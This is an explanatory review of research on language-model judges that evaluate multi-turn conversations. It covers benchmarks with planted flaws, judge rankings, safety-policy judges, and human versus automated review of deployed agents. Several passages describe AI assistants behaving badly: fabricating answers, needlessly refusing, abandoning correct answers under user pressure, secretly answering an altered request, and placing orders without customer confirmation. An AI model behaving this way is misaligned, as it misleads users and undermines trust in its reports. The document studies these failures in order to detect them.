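Both conversations have to contain the situation that invites the flaw. Suppose the planted flaw is a fabrication and the document is a café's price list, which doesn't mention ingredients. In the worse conversation, the customer asks whether the muffins contain nuts and the assistant makes up an answer. If the customer in the better conversation asked only about prices, a judge could choose correctly by rejecting the conversation with an unanswerable question, without checking the reply. So the customer in the better conversation also asks something the price list can't answer, and the assistant says it doesn't know.

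Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write the good and flawed conversations separately, so the questions and replies differ throughout. If they had copied a good conversation and spoiled one reply, a judge could have found the flaw by looking for the only difference.

These are therefore not contrast pairs, and a judge could find most of the flaws by reading one turn and the document. Only self-contradictions and forgotten instructions, about a quarter of the pairs (167 of 652), always require reading an earlier turn.

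### Checking the planted flaws

A model may fail to write the requested flaw or accidentally add another. After generating 1,200 pairs, GPT-5.5 checked them using the intended location of each flaw. It rejected 163 pairs because the conversations didn't follow their plans and 210 because a reply other than the intended one made a claim the document didn't support. Another six had unworkable plans.

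Disorganisation was the hardest flaw to plant, and only 30 of 174 attempts reached the final set. The flawed reply has to present the right facts in an order confusing enough to count as a flaw, but very confusing replies tend to omit some of the facts or get them wrong.

Of the 821 pairs that passed these checks, the researchers dropped 118 on which every judge got the same result, since those pairs could not reveal differences between judges. They then examined 120 of the remaining 703 themselves and removed 17 that were mislabelled or ambiguous. Finally, they removed the 34 hardest pairs because faulty labels were most common among them.

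Some faulty pairs probably remain. If the 120 examined pairs were typical, about 80 of the 583 unexamined pairs would also be faulty, and removing 34 would leave at least 7% of the final set faulty. The paper describes the 120 as a random sample in one place, but elsewhere says they came from the pairs most likely to be faulty. If so, the true rate would be lower. The checkers also saw the intended answer and every judge's verdict, which may have made them too ready to accept the label.

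### How 21 judges compared

Tang and colleagues tested 21 general-purpose models as judges. They rated judges and pairs on a single scale, much as chess ratings compare players. A judge "wins" against a pair by getting all three parts right, and the chance of that is

*P*(judge is right) = *θ*<sub>judge</sub> / (*θ*<sub>judge</sub> + *θ*<sub>pair</sub>)

where *θ* is the strength of the judge or the difficulty of the pair. The published rating is 1500 + 400 log<sub>10</sub> *θ*, so a judge rated 400 points above a pair has odds of 10 to 1 of getting it right.

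The ratings ranged from 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 762 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The table shows the formula's results for some of these ratings on a typical needless refusal, rated 849, and a typical missing clarification, rated 1525.

| Judge | Rating | Chance on a typical needless refusal | Chance on a typical missing clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 99.8% | 92% |
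| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 99% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 98% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1307 | 93% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

Every judge saw every turn of both conversations, so none of these errors came from missing context. The judges either reached the wrong verdict or gave the wrong reason for the right one. The differences are too large to be explained by a few faulty labels.

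Judges that wrote longer answers did not always judge better. Several mid-ranked judges wrote 7,000 to 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, ranked sixth at less than a tenth of Gemini's cost.

The ratings are better for comparing judges than for predicting how many mistakes they will make in use. The set leaves out pairs that every judge got right, which makes judges look worse, and the hardest pairs, which makes them look better. The instructions also defined all seven flaws and told the judge that one conversation contained exactly one bad reply, whereas a judge in ordinary use has to decide whether anything is wrong.

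In a variant closer to ordinary use, the judges scored each conversation in a sample of 100 pairs separately, from 1 to 10. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good conversations over 4 points higher than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the gap was less than 1 point, so a score from one of them would be a poor guide to whether a conversation contained a serious mistake.

### Whether flaws that span turns are harder to find

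In RankJudge, the hardest flaws for judges were missing clarification and disorganisation, with median ratings of 1525 and 1475. Fabrication and needless refusal were the easiest, both at 849. Self-contradictions and forgotten instructions, which can require judges to compare a reply with something much earlier, fell in between. The researchers removed the 34 hardest pairs, which included only five of the 172 pairs with these two flaws but 23 of the 126 with a missing clarification.

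This doesn't mean that judges can easily connect distant turns. The example that Tang and colleagues print in full has only three turns, and in a conversation that short, an early instruction is always close to the reply that breaks it. Judges might do much worse if the instruction came 40 turns earlier.

Missing clarification may be hard to judge partly because the right answer is debatable. The judge has to decide whether a question was ambiguous enough that the assistant should have asked what the user meant. People might disagree about this too, and 11 of the 17 pairs that the researchers rejected by hand were missing-clarification pairs.

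### Calling every flaw evasion

Weaker judges tended to label flaws as evasion regardless of their actual type. Evasion accounts for about 17% of the final set, but the judge with the strongest bias applied the label to nearly 60% of pairs, 42 percentage points too many. The weakest judges underused "missing clarification" and "needless refusal" by about 15 and 18 points, respectively. The best judge used each label within 2 points of its true share.

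In one pair, an assistant discussing a machine learning paper said it couldn't tell whether certain settings were learned in training, although the paper stated that they were not. gpt-oss-20b picked the right conversation and turn but received no credit because it labeled the flaw as evasion instead of a needless refusal. Evasion is a defensible description of the reply, and the result would still have been correct for someone who only wanted to know which conversation was better.

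A judge that habitually gives the same answer can also be right by luck. In a pair about an agricultural company's annual report, the planted flaw was an evasion, and all 21 judges named it correctly. gpt-oss-20b got everything right on this pair, while GPT-5.5, the second-ranked judge, chose the wrong conversation.

To check how much the labels mattered, Tang and colleagues recalculated the ratings without requiring judges to name the right type of flaw. The gaps between judges narrowed, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means an identical order). The weaker judges were therefore worse at finding the flaw as well as at naming it.

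### Changing the prompt or the author of the test

Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues studied its mistakes and wrote four prompts to prevent them. The first gave hints about easily confused flaws, and the second made the judge argue for and against two or three candidates before choosing. The third added explicit decision rules, and the fourth began with five diagnostic questions, such as whether the assistant had contradicted anything it said earlier. None brought Opus 4.7 up to the level of Sonnet 4.6 or of its own predecessor, Opus 4.6.

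The researchers conclude that prompting can't make up for a lack of ability, and that evaluators should change judges instead. But they also suggest that Opus 4.7 did badly because it can choose how long to think and decided too quickly, writing only 549 tokens per pair on average. If so, a setting that makes the model think for longer might help even though a new prompt did not. One judge and four prompts are also a narrow basis for general advice.

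GPT-5.5 had an advantage because it wrote the test. When Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set of pairs from the same kinds of documents, GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The new set had only 107 usable pairs, so some of the movement could be chance, but both models ranked higher on the pairs they wrote. A model may recognise its own planted flaws more easily because it interprets each flaw the same way when it writes and when it judges.

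### When the policy conflicts with the judge's habits

What a judge model learned in training about bad replies and dangerous requests may override the text it is given. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula and colleagues tested this on 13 judges, including three built specifically for safety. For each request, the judge received a written policy and had to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

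The researchers measured how often a verdict changed when they added an explanation of the request, and how often it changed when they altered the policy:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub> + *c*<sub>i</sub>, *s*) ≠ *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *s*)]

steerability = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *s*′) ≠ *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>, *s*)]

Here *f* is the judge's verdict, *x*<sub>i</sub> is one of *N* requests, *c*<sub>i</sub> is the explanation, and *s* and *s*′ are two policies. The bracket is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. Neither measure shows whether a change makes the verdict better or worse. A judge that already understands every request should have a sensitivity of zero, while one that answers at random would score high on both measures. The researchers therefore also compared the verdicts with human labels.

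Explanations help most when a request contains something that wasn't in the judge's training data. For example, a policy might forbid requests about alcohol, and a user might write "alky", a new slang word for it. A judge that wasn't trained on the word needs the definition. Alloula and colleagues collected 194 English requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, around when many of the judges' training data ended. Explaining the new terms raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%, to only around 0.66.

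The benefit varied between judges. One gained 0.09, while another did slightly worse with the explanations. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explanations of regional terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because most of the judges could already interpret the terms. Verdicts were more likely to change when a request contained rarer words, which is consistent with explanations affecting verdicts mainly when the judge would otherwise be uncertain.

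Changing the policy changed the judges' verdicts less than it should have. One altered policy made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sex unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a request for support resources. On the multilingual requests, a judge that followed these policies would have changed over 15% of its verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average, so they missed at least two-thirds of the necessary changes. Removing the original policy made almost no difference to their accuracy, which suggests they had hardly been using it.

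Poor reading comprehension doesn't seem to be the main cause. When a deliberately absurd policy made only ball sports unsafe, most judges applied it with over 95% accuracy to material about sport and other harmless topics. Their habits interfered more when they applied the same policy to the multilingual requests. None of these requests mentioned sport, so all of them should have counted as safe, but some judges, including the Claude models, still called 15% to 45% of them unsafe.

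The researchers then removed the words "safe" and "unsafe" and asked the judges to sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2" using the same definitions. Verdicts changed more than twice as often with the altered policies. The table shows balanced accuracy on the multilingual requests, where guessing gives 50%.

| Policy | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "Category 1" or "category 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% |
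| Self-harm always safe, sex always unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| Any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% |

Neutral labels helped a great deal with the policy in the second row but very little with the stricter one in the third. Under the stricter policy, they lowered the judges' accuracy on replies to these requests from 68.4% to 49.4%. They improved accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, which covered both altered policies and various sets of requests and replies, so they are worth trying but need to be tested on the material being judged.

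Resistance to a new policy is sometimes useful in a judge model. Developers may want a safety judge to keep flagging dangerous requests even if someone rewrites its instructions. But a school that forbids any mention of alcohol can't rely on a judge that resists new policies to enforce its rule. Alloula and colleagues found that the judges most willing to follow a new policy were not reliably the most accurate or the most responsive to explanations, so an evaluator has to test each property separately.

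These experiments use single requests, with the policy and explanation in the same prompt, so they apply to conversations only by analogy. If the school states its rule in the first turn and a pupil asks for a recipe with wine in the tenth, a judge has to connect the request to the rule before it can apply it. Making the rule easier to find would solve that problem, but the judge may still approve the reply because recipes with wine are usually harmless.

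### Judging answers against a document

Context can also be a document that the answer is supposed to rely on. ContextualJudgeBench (2025) has judges use such a document to choose the better of two answers to a single question. According to *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), its 2,000 pairs cover appropriate refusal, faithfulness to the document, completeness and conciseness. Alloula and colleagues report that the best judge in the original study, OpenAI's o1, barely reached 55% accuracy.

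The meaning of that figure depends on how the pairs were shown. A judge that guesses would score 50% if it saw each pair once, but only 25% if it had to choose the better answer in both orders. The figure's meaning also depends on how the benchmark ranks different qualities, because a complete answer may be less concise. The result is still consistent with RankJudge's, since judges in both tests made mistakes even though they had the relevant material. o1 is an old model, and newer ones may do considerably better.

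### The same argument as a user's objection

How an argument is presented to a model can matter as much as its content. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and collected cases where another model gave a different answer. In one setting, a user sent the other model's reasoning as an objection in the next turn. In another, the first model acted as a judge and compared its own answer with the other model's in a single prompt.

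The researchers chose the cases so that about half the original answers were right. When the original answer was wrong, the challenging answer was always right. A model should therefore keep its answer about half the time and switch the other half. In a third setting, the user gave no reasons and wrote only a statement such as "The answer should be C."

| Setting | Abandoned a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Right at the end, if half were right at first |
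|---|---|---|---|
| Judge compares both answers | 31% | 56% | 62% |
| User objects and gives the full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61% |
| User asserts another answer | 76% | 93% | 59% |

Seven of the eight models switched answers more often when the reasoning came from a user than when they acted as a judge. The effect was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which abandoned 80% of its right answers when a user objected and 43% as a judge. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which switched more often as a judge.

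Kim and Khashabi call side-by-side judging the most reliable way to correct errors, but it led to final accuracy less than two percentage points higher than a reasoned objection did. Models gave in more readily to the objection whether the user was right or wrong, so the extra corrections nearly made up for the extra mistakes. The prompts also differed in wording, which may account for some of the gap.

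The experiment doesn't cover a judge that reads someone else's conversation in which a user objects. Such a judge isn't under pressure to agree with the user, but it might still take the objection as evidence that the assistant was wrong. An evaluator could test this by adding or removing the objection while keeping the assistant's answer the same. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) proposes a similar approach for groups of AI agents that see each other's work. It measures how other agents' contributions change an answer separately from how they change the judge's verdict, and checks the judge against answers of known quality. It finds that verdicts can depend on the set-up of the evaluation as well as on the system under test.

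### Reward models trained on the last turn

Some of a judge's habits may come from its training examples. A *reward model* is a judge whose scores developers use as the reward when they train an assistant. It usually learns from pairs of conversations in which one is better than the other. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that widely used collections consist mostly of pairs of single-turn conversations and pairs of longer conversations that differ only in the last turn.

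Training adjusts the scores *R* to increase

log *σ*(*R*(better) − *R*(worse))

where *σ* turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If two conversations share all their turns except the last, any part of the score that depends only on the shared turns cancels out in the subtraction. The model then gets no practice at judging whether those turns were good. It can still learn whether the last reply suits what came before, but only if that was why one reply was better.

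Li and colleagues created pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue the beginning of an existing conversation in two versions, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In the worse version, the assistant secretly altered each request and answered the altered one. For example, if a user asked for a vegetarian lasagne recipe, the assistant might give a good recipe for a meat lasagne.

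The researchers trained one reward model on about 73,000 existing pairs and another on those plus 31,000 new ones. They then used each model to choose the best of two, four or eight possible replies at every turn of a three-turn conversation. Gemini 1.5 Pro generally preferred the conversations chosen by the model with the extra training. That model also scored slightly higher on RewardBench, a mostly single-turn test (87.2% versus 85.7%).

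Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the new pairs and also judged the conversations, so the new reward model may simply have learned Gemini's preferences. No people compared the results. The new pairs may also teach less about context than their length suggests, because a judge could often tell from a single turn that the reply answered the wrong question. Li and colleagues compared the new model only with one trained on the original pairs. Comparing it with a third model, trained on 31,000 new pairs that differed only in the last turn, would have shown whether the improvement came from spreading the differences over several turns.

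## Automated verdicts compared with human review of deployed systems

Deployed systems make mistakes that nobody planted or anticipated, and people usually have to read conversations to find them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of teams that run AI agents, found that 74% of those surveyed have people check the results and 52% use a judge model. In its case studies, every team that used a judge also used human review.

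### An ordering agent and its release check

*Catching One in Five* compares human review with automated checks on an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and answers questions in English or Mandarin, and it should place an order only after the customer confirms it. The agent is a real product, but the conversations in the study came from a program rather than real customers. The program chose a scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation, and generated conversations with five to nine user turns.

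A judge model gave each conversation a pass or fail on three qualities: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalisation. It could also add a note about a suspected bug. A separate check gave the overall verdict, which could block a release.

An analyst read the full conversations, including the agent's use of its software tools, and recorded a pattern only if the same fault recurred. In one batch, the analyst found nine patterns, of which the automated system had caught two (22%). In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, but the release check failed none of the conversations.

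These numbers are small. The 95% interval for the first result, 2 of 9, runs from 6% to 55%. The two results also seem to measure different things. Judging by their numbering, the 100 conversations include the smaller batch. Since the release check failed none of the 100, it cannot have caught two patterns in that batch, and the "2 of 9" may instead count what the judge recorded. The paper describes the 23 defects as entries in a log, and a failing score from the judge automatically adds an entry to that log, so the judge may have found some of the defects before the analyst did.

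### Defects that take several turns to see

The researchers sorted typical defects by how much of the conversation someone has to read to recognise them. They describe the judge's recall in words, without counts for individual rows.

| Defect | What someone has to read | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up statistic | One turn | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn, checked against the cart | Low |
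| Item in the cart that the customer never ordered | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent stuck in a handover to staff after the customer cancels it | Whole conversation | Almost none |
| Agent loses track of the order it last proposed | Whole conversation | Almost none |

In one case, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions having just realised that they are allergic to dairy and tells the agent to confirm anyway. The agent can confirm at once if the cart contains only black coffee, but should first point out the milk if it contains a latte. The judge classified this case under brand voice. A judge given only the last turn might not have the cart's contents, but it could still detect an agent ignoring the allergy altogether, because the customer mentions the allergy in the same message as the request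 to confirm.

Another customer asks for the total for a flat white, then how much caffeine it contains and whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally writes "ok cool, just confirm my order". The order and its price are three turns back. If the agent has since changed the price without saying so, its confirmation can still look normal. Missing context matters much more here because the same final exchange could be right or wrong depending on the earlier turns, which creates the error floor described earlier. For both cases, the paper prints the customer's messages but not the agent's replies, so outsiders can't check exactly what went wrong.

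### Missing context or a faulty rubric

The researchers' data suggest that much of the failure to catch defects involving several turns came from the rubric and the release check, though the researchers argue that a judge scoring one turn at a time cannot detect such defects. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. Of these, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge scored 113 of them under "brand voice". The rubric had no category for keeping track of an order, respecting limits, recovering from mistakes or safety. Half of the 30 patterns that human reviewers found across the study fall into those four categories.

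None of the 125 notes led to a failed release check, because the check does not use the judge's scores. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, doesn't reply or breaks a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not replied. Its record of 0 out of 23 would have been the same with a perfect judge, so it is not evidence of how well a judge model can follow a conversation.

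The pattern in the table also has more than one possible explanation. The judge can record a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language as a brand-voice fault, but most of the defects with the lowest recall have no suitable category. The judge may miss them because it lacks context, because it has nowhere to record them, or both. Adding the missing categories and judging the same conversations again would help separate these explanations. The researchers propose this experiment but have not run it.

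The paper is also unclear about what the judge read. It says the judge scored the transcript when describing the system, but later discusses the judge as scoring single turns. The notes fit the first account better, since a judge that saw only the last turn would have had little basis for so many comments about carts and confirmations.

However, the notes do not establish that the judge found real defects. A keyword search sorted them by subject, and the paper does not report how many were correct. Two people reviewed 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, which together made 16 different conversations, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets are similar, the reviewers would have found no defect in about two-thirds of the conversations with notes. Some of those notes may still be right, since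 each reviewer missed defects that the other caught, but counting every note as a failure in the release check would probably block many good conversations.

The study covers a single product, and its authors work for Lumivate, apparently the company behind the agent. This gave them access to logs that outsiders rarely see, but it also meant they were judging their employer's work. The count of 23 defects depends on one analyst. The program also favoured scenarios likely to cause errors across turns, such as complicated dietary needs, so the judge might catch a larger share of defects in ordinary orders.

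### Human and automated scores for voice agents

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared people's scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 retail and telecom conversations. People and the models gave similar average scores for how efficiently the agent used its turns. They differed most on safety in the telecom conversations, where people's average scores were three to six times the models'. The models gave much higher scores than people did for whether the agent achieved the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors. In the telecom conversations, people's scores on this measure were 12% to 27% of the models'.

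Each average covers about 40 conversations, so the comparison can't show which conversations people and judges disagreed about, or who was right. The three human reviewers also sometimes disagreed widely with each other. For one set of telecom conversations, they counted an average of 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns for an agent to recover from an error. The researchers work for Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software, and the conversations seem to come from benchmark tasks rather than live calls.

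Human review was also slow. Reviewers took 24 to 36 minutes per case to read the conversation alongside a text version and an ideal version.

### Estimating the true defect rate

Because people can't read everything, evaluators may want to estimate the true defect rate from the share of conversations that a judge flags. Rogan and Gladen published a way of doing this for medical screening tests in 1978. It requires the judge's recall and its *specificity*, the share of sound conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, the flagged cases are a mixture of real ones and false alarms:

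flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 4% of a café's conversations, catches 20% of the defective ones and never flags a sound one. The estimated true defect rate is (0.04 + 1 − 1) / (0.20 + 1 − 1), or 20%. In 1,000 conversations, 200 would be defective and the judge would flag 40 of them.

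Even a few false alarms change the answer considerably. The table keeps the flagged rate at 4% and recall at 20%.

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 99% | 16% |
| 98% | 11% |
| 96% | 0% |
| 95% | −7% |

At a specificity of 96%, false alarms alone could account for every flag. A negative corrected rate means the figures are inconsistent, often because the specificity was estimated from too few examples. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that three of four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero because the specificity was based on only three human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative rates to zero, which makes them possible but not necessarily accurate.

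The correction can also lower a rate. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, but the corrected estimate was 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because specificity was estimated from only 32 people.

When a judge flags nothing, the correction gives zero if the specificity is 100% and a negative number if it is lower. For the ordering agent, the correction would therefore have estimated no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23. *Catching One in Five* concludes that a flagged rate of zero gives no information about the true rate. That is right for this release check because its recall for bad replies is also zero, which makes the correction zero divided by zero. But a flagged rate of zero is informative when the judge is known to have 20% recall, because if a fifth of conversations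 were defective, the judge would flag none in a random 100 only about 2% of the time.

The recall figure is uncertain too. Its interval for the ordering agent is 6% to 55%, so a flagged rate of 4% with no false alarms could mean a true rate from 7% to 63%. The researchers also point out that they measured recall over patterns, whereas the correction needs recall over individual turns or conversations, whichever the flagged rate is based on.

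*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include this uncertainty in a confidence interval. In one of its examples, an interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled cases, which would take 80 to 120 hours to label at the voice reviewers' pace. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the interval can widen sharply when recall and specificity sum to only slightly more than 1, as they do for a judge that misses most defects.

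The correction also assumes that recall and specificity stay the same in the conversations under test. This is a particular problem when a judge is much worse at finding errors that span turns than errors visible in one turn. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations contain an error visible in one turn, and another 100 contain one that spans turns. A judge catches 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, so its overall recall is 32.5%, and the correction rightly gives a defect rate of 20%. If the developers then fix all the single-turn errors, the judge will flag only five conversations. With the old recall, the correction will give a defect rate of 1.5%, when the true rate is 10%.

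### Problems in returned conversations

The six types of mistake in *Hy-MultiTurn* came from human review of a Chinese chatbot's failed conversations. The table lists them, with examples from the benchmark, from most to least common in a later audit by Ye and colleagues.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Not carrying out accumulated requirements | Removing an ingredient from a recipe but leaving it in the steps |
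| Misreading a reference | Taking "it" to mean the latest support ticket instead of an earlier type |
| Acting before the conditions are met | Listing quarantine actions for medicines without formal approval |
| Forgetting a fact mentioned in passing | Recommending lilies to someone with a cat |
| Using an outdated value | Quoting a subscription price that the user has since changed |
| Choosing the wrong object | Confusing office plants that differ in only one detail |

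For the audit, Ye and colleagues sampled 2,000 other conversations, of which 1,875 received usable labels. They found a substantive problem in 1,354 (72.2%). Of these, 47.5% fitted one of the six types, or 34.3% of all labelled conversations. The other problems were mostly made-up facts, failed tools, cut-off replies, lack of expertise or safety errors.

The 47.5% is only a rough estimate of how often the chatbot lost track across turns. The labels recorded only the most severe problem in each conversation, so they could miss a forgotten instruction in a reply that also contained a serious fabrication. But the most common type includes failures to meet many detailed requirements, which might also happen if the user gave them all in one message. A language model helped assign the labels, and Ye and colleagues do not report that a person checked them.

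An earlier filter had selected conversations likely to contain problems, so the 72.2% does not estimate how often the chatbot fails in general. The conversations came from a pool of "returned" conversations, a term the paper does not define. The sample also included only conversations with at least four user turns, which give the chatbot more chances to make mistakes and may be long because something has already gone wrong.

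A less heavily selected sample had a much lower failure rate. For *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked students to submit ordinary ChatGPT conversations with notes on what they wanted and how it went. By the students' own accounts, 23.1% of 194 conversations failed. The rate was 30.0% when the student had sent a follow-up message and 12.0% when they had not. People often write again because the first answer was poor, so this difference doesn't show that longer conversations cause failures. The students also chose which conversations to submit, so this sample isn't typical traffic either.

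Collecting only conversations in which users complained would miss many failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model labelled 63% as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. Among failed conversations with more than one user turn, that share was 50%. Newer models failed less often when they answered a sample of the single-turn requests.

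Those labels depend on models' judgments too. Two models agreed on 86% of conversations when they read the transcripts, and on 94% when they read only a list of signals that models had extracted from the transcripts. Both read the same list, so their higher agreement does not mean the labels were more accurate. The most common type of failure was a user leaving abruptly, which a satisfied user might also do.

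Even a person who reads the whole transcript may not know whether a conversation succeeded. One student in Ojewale and colleagues' study sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5. Nothing in the transcript indicated a failure, but the student wrote that about 10% of the information was inaccurate.

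## Ways of giving a judge the context it needs

Adding the missing categories to the ordering agent's rubric would define what its judge should check for, but evaluators also have to decide what context to give it. The table compares six options, using the example of a customer who mentions a milk allergy early in a conversation and later confirms an order for two lattes.

| What the judge gets | Main cost | Why it might still pass the lattes |
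|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | A longer input for every verdict | It overlooks the allergy or doesn't connect it with the order |
| The last few turns | A slightly longer input | The customer mentioned the allergy before those turns |
| A summary of earlier turns | Writing and checking summaries | The summary leaves out the allergy |
| Labels for each turn, or scores for each segment | Extra model calls | Neither connects the allergy with the order |
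| A question written for this conversation | A person's time for each conversation | The question is only about the price limit |
| The final state of the ordering system | Building a system to test against | The check only compares the order with the customer's request |

### The whole transcript

MT-Bench, an early test of chat assistants, has 80 questions that each come with a follow-up, such as "Rewrite your previous response. Start every sentence with the letter A." A judge comparing two assistants has to keep track of two questions and four replies. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) first put each turn in a separate prompt. GPT-4 could then fail to identify which earlier reply the follow-up referred to, and in their printed example, it reached an inaccurate verdict as a result. They report that putting both complete conversations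 in one prompt and telling the judge to focus on the second question greatly reduced the problem. They support this with an example but give no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

On the second turn of MT-Bench, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 85% of comparisons in which neither declared a tie, while pairs of experts agreed on 82%. The figures for the first turn were almost the same. But MT-Bench conversations have only two turns, and the benchmark is now too easy to separate the best assistants, which score above 9 out of 10 according to Ye and colleagues.

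Giving a judge the full transcript removes the errors that missing context makes unavoidable, but the judge can still overlook flaws. RankJudge (Tang et al.) showed every judge every turn, and the weaker judges missed most of the harder flaws.

A judge may also become more lenient as a conversation goes on. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro score each turn of simulated conversations on qualities such as empathy, and compared some of its scores with scores from five people. On a five-point scale, the judge's empathy scores were 0.18 points above the people's average on early turns and 0.50 points above on late turns.

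This drift matters because the study also found that 16 of 17 assistants became more empathetic after the first two turns. On one of its two sets of simulated users, the typical rise was about 10 points out of 100. The judge's extra leniency equals 6.4 points on that scale, so it could account for more than half of the rise. But the comparison with people covered only 59 turns from ten conversations, and the people could see the judge's scores, which may have pulled their own ratings closer to the judge's and hidden some of the leniency. An evaluator can check for the same drift by having people score early and late turns without seeing the judge's scores.

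### Recent turns and summaries

A judge that scores every turn of a ten-turn conversation reads 27 turns in total if it sees only the current turn and the two before it, compared with 55 if it rereads the conversation so far each time. For a 100-turn conversation, the totals are 297 and 5,050.

Showing a judge only recent turns gives it less to read, but sets a minimum error rate for verdicts that depend on anything older. People often state allergies and lasting rules once, near the start, so a window of recent turns is a poor choice for checking whether an assistant respects them. Making the window slightly larger may not help much. When Behnam and colleagues gave an assistant the last ten messages instead of the last three, its replies hardly improved.

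A summary can cover the whole conversation in a short text, but in Tannenbaum's experiment almost a third of an assistant's answers still differed materially when a summary replaced the history. A judge given a summary could miss important details too. The summariser can read the reply first and look for earlier facts that bear on it, but then it does part of the judging. If it doesn't realise that the milk allergy matters, the judge never learns of it. The assistant under test shouldn't write the summary, because it may repeat its own misunderstanding.

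When a judge needs to know which instructions apply, a list of the rules in force is safer than a free-form summary because people or code can check the list. Canaverde and colleagues gave their judge a list of the rules to check.

### Labelled turns and segment scores

A judge can also annotate the conversation before giving a verdict. *Amulet* (Ramnath, Mudgil et al., 2025) tests two kinds of annotation. *Dialogue acts* describe what a turn does. For example, "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?" gives positive feedback, thanks the assistant and asks a question. *Conversational maxims* are principles for a good contribution, such as being truthful, relevant and clear. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed them in 1975, and *Amulet* uses an extended list of 12 that also covers an assistant's honesty about its limits.

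The judge still reads the full conversation, so the annotations organise the context without adding to it. GPT-4o chose between two final replies in conversations with at least four user messages, and the researchers compared its choices with existing preference labels. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders and had to be right both times to score, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows accuracy on three collections.

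| Method | Anthropic | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge that explains its choice | 55.9% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| Dialogue acts | 59.8% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| Maxims | 49.8% | 62.2% | 69.9% |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims, then the plain judge | 64.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| INF-ORM, a large reward model | 68.7% | 84.1% | 77.7% |
| Dialogue acts, then maxims, then INF-ORM | 67.0% | 84.2% | 83.1% |

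Used on their own, maxim annotations made the judge less accurate on all three collections, while dialogue-act annotations made it more accurate on two and less accurate on the third. A repeat of the dialogue-act test on the Anthropic collection scored 58%, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The combined methods did better, partly because they had more chances to reach a decision. When a judge gives conflicting answers in the two orders, a single method fails, but a combined one tries the next method. On the Anthropic collection, using all three steps instead of dialogue acts alone added 4.3 percentage points of right answers and 6.6 points of wrong ones, so settling those conflicts at random would probably have worked better. On WildFeedback, the extra steps were right about two-thirds of the time.

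The three-step method can take six model calls per pair, compared with two for the plain judge. Ramnath and colleagues also warn that the annotations can't distinguish between replies when the whole conversation is about one narrow task, such as editing code. A coffee order is similarly narrow, and labelling "I can't have milk" as information from the customer doesn't show that it conflicts with a latte.

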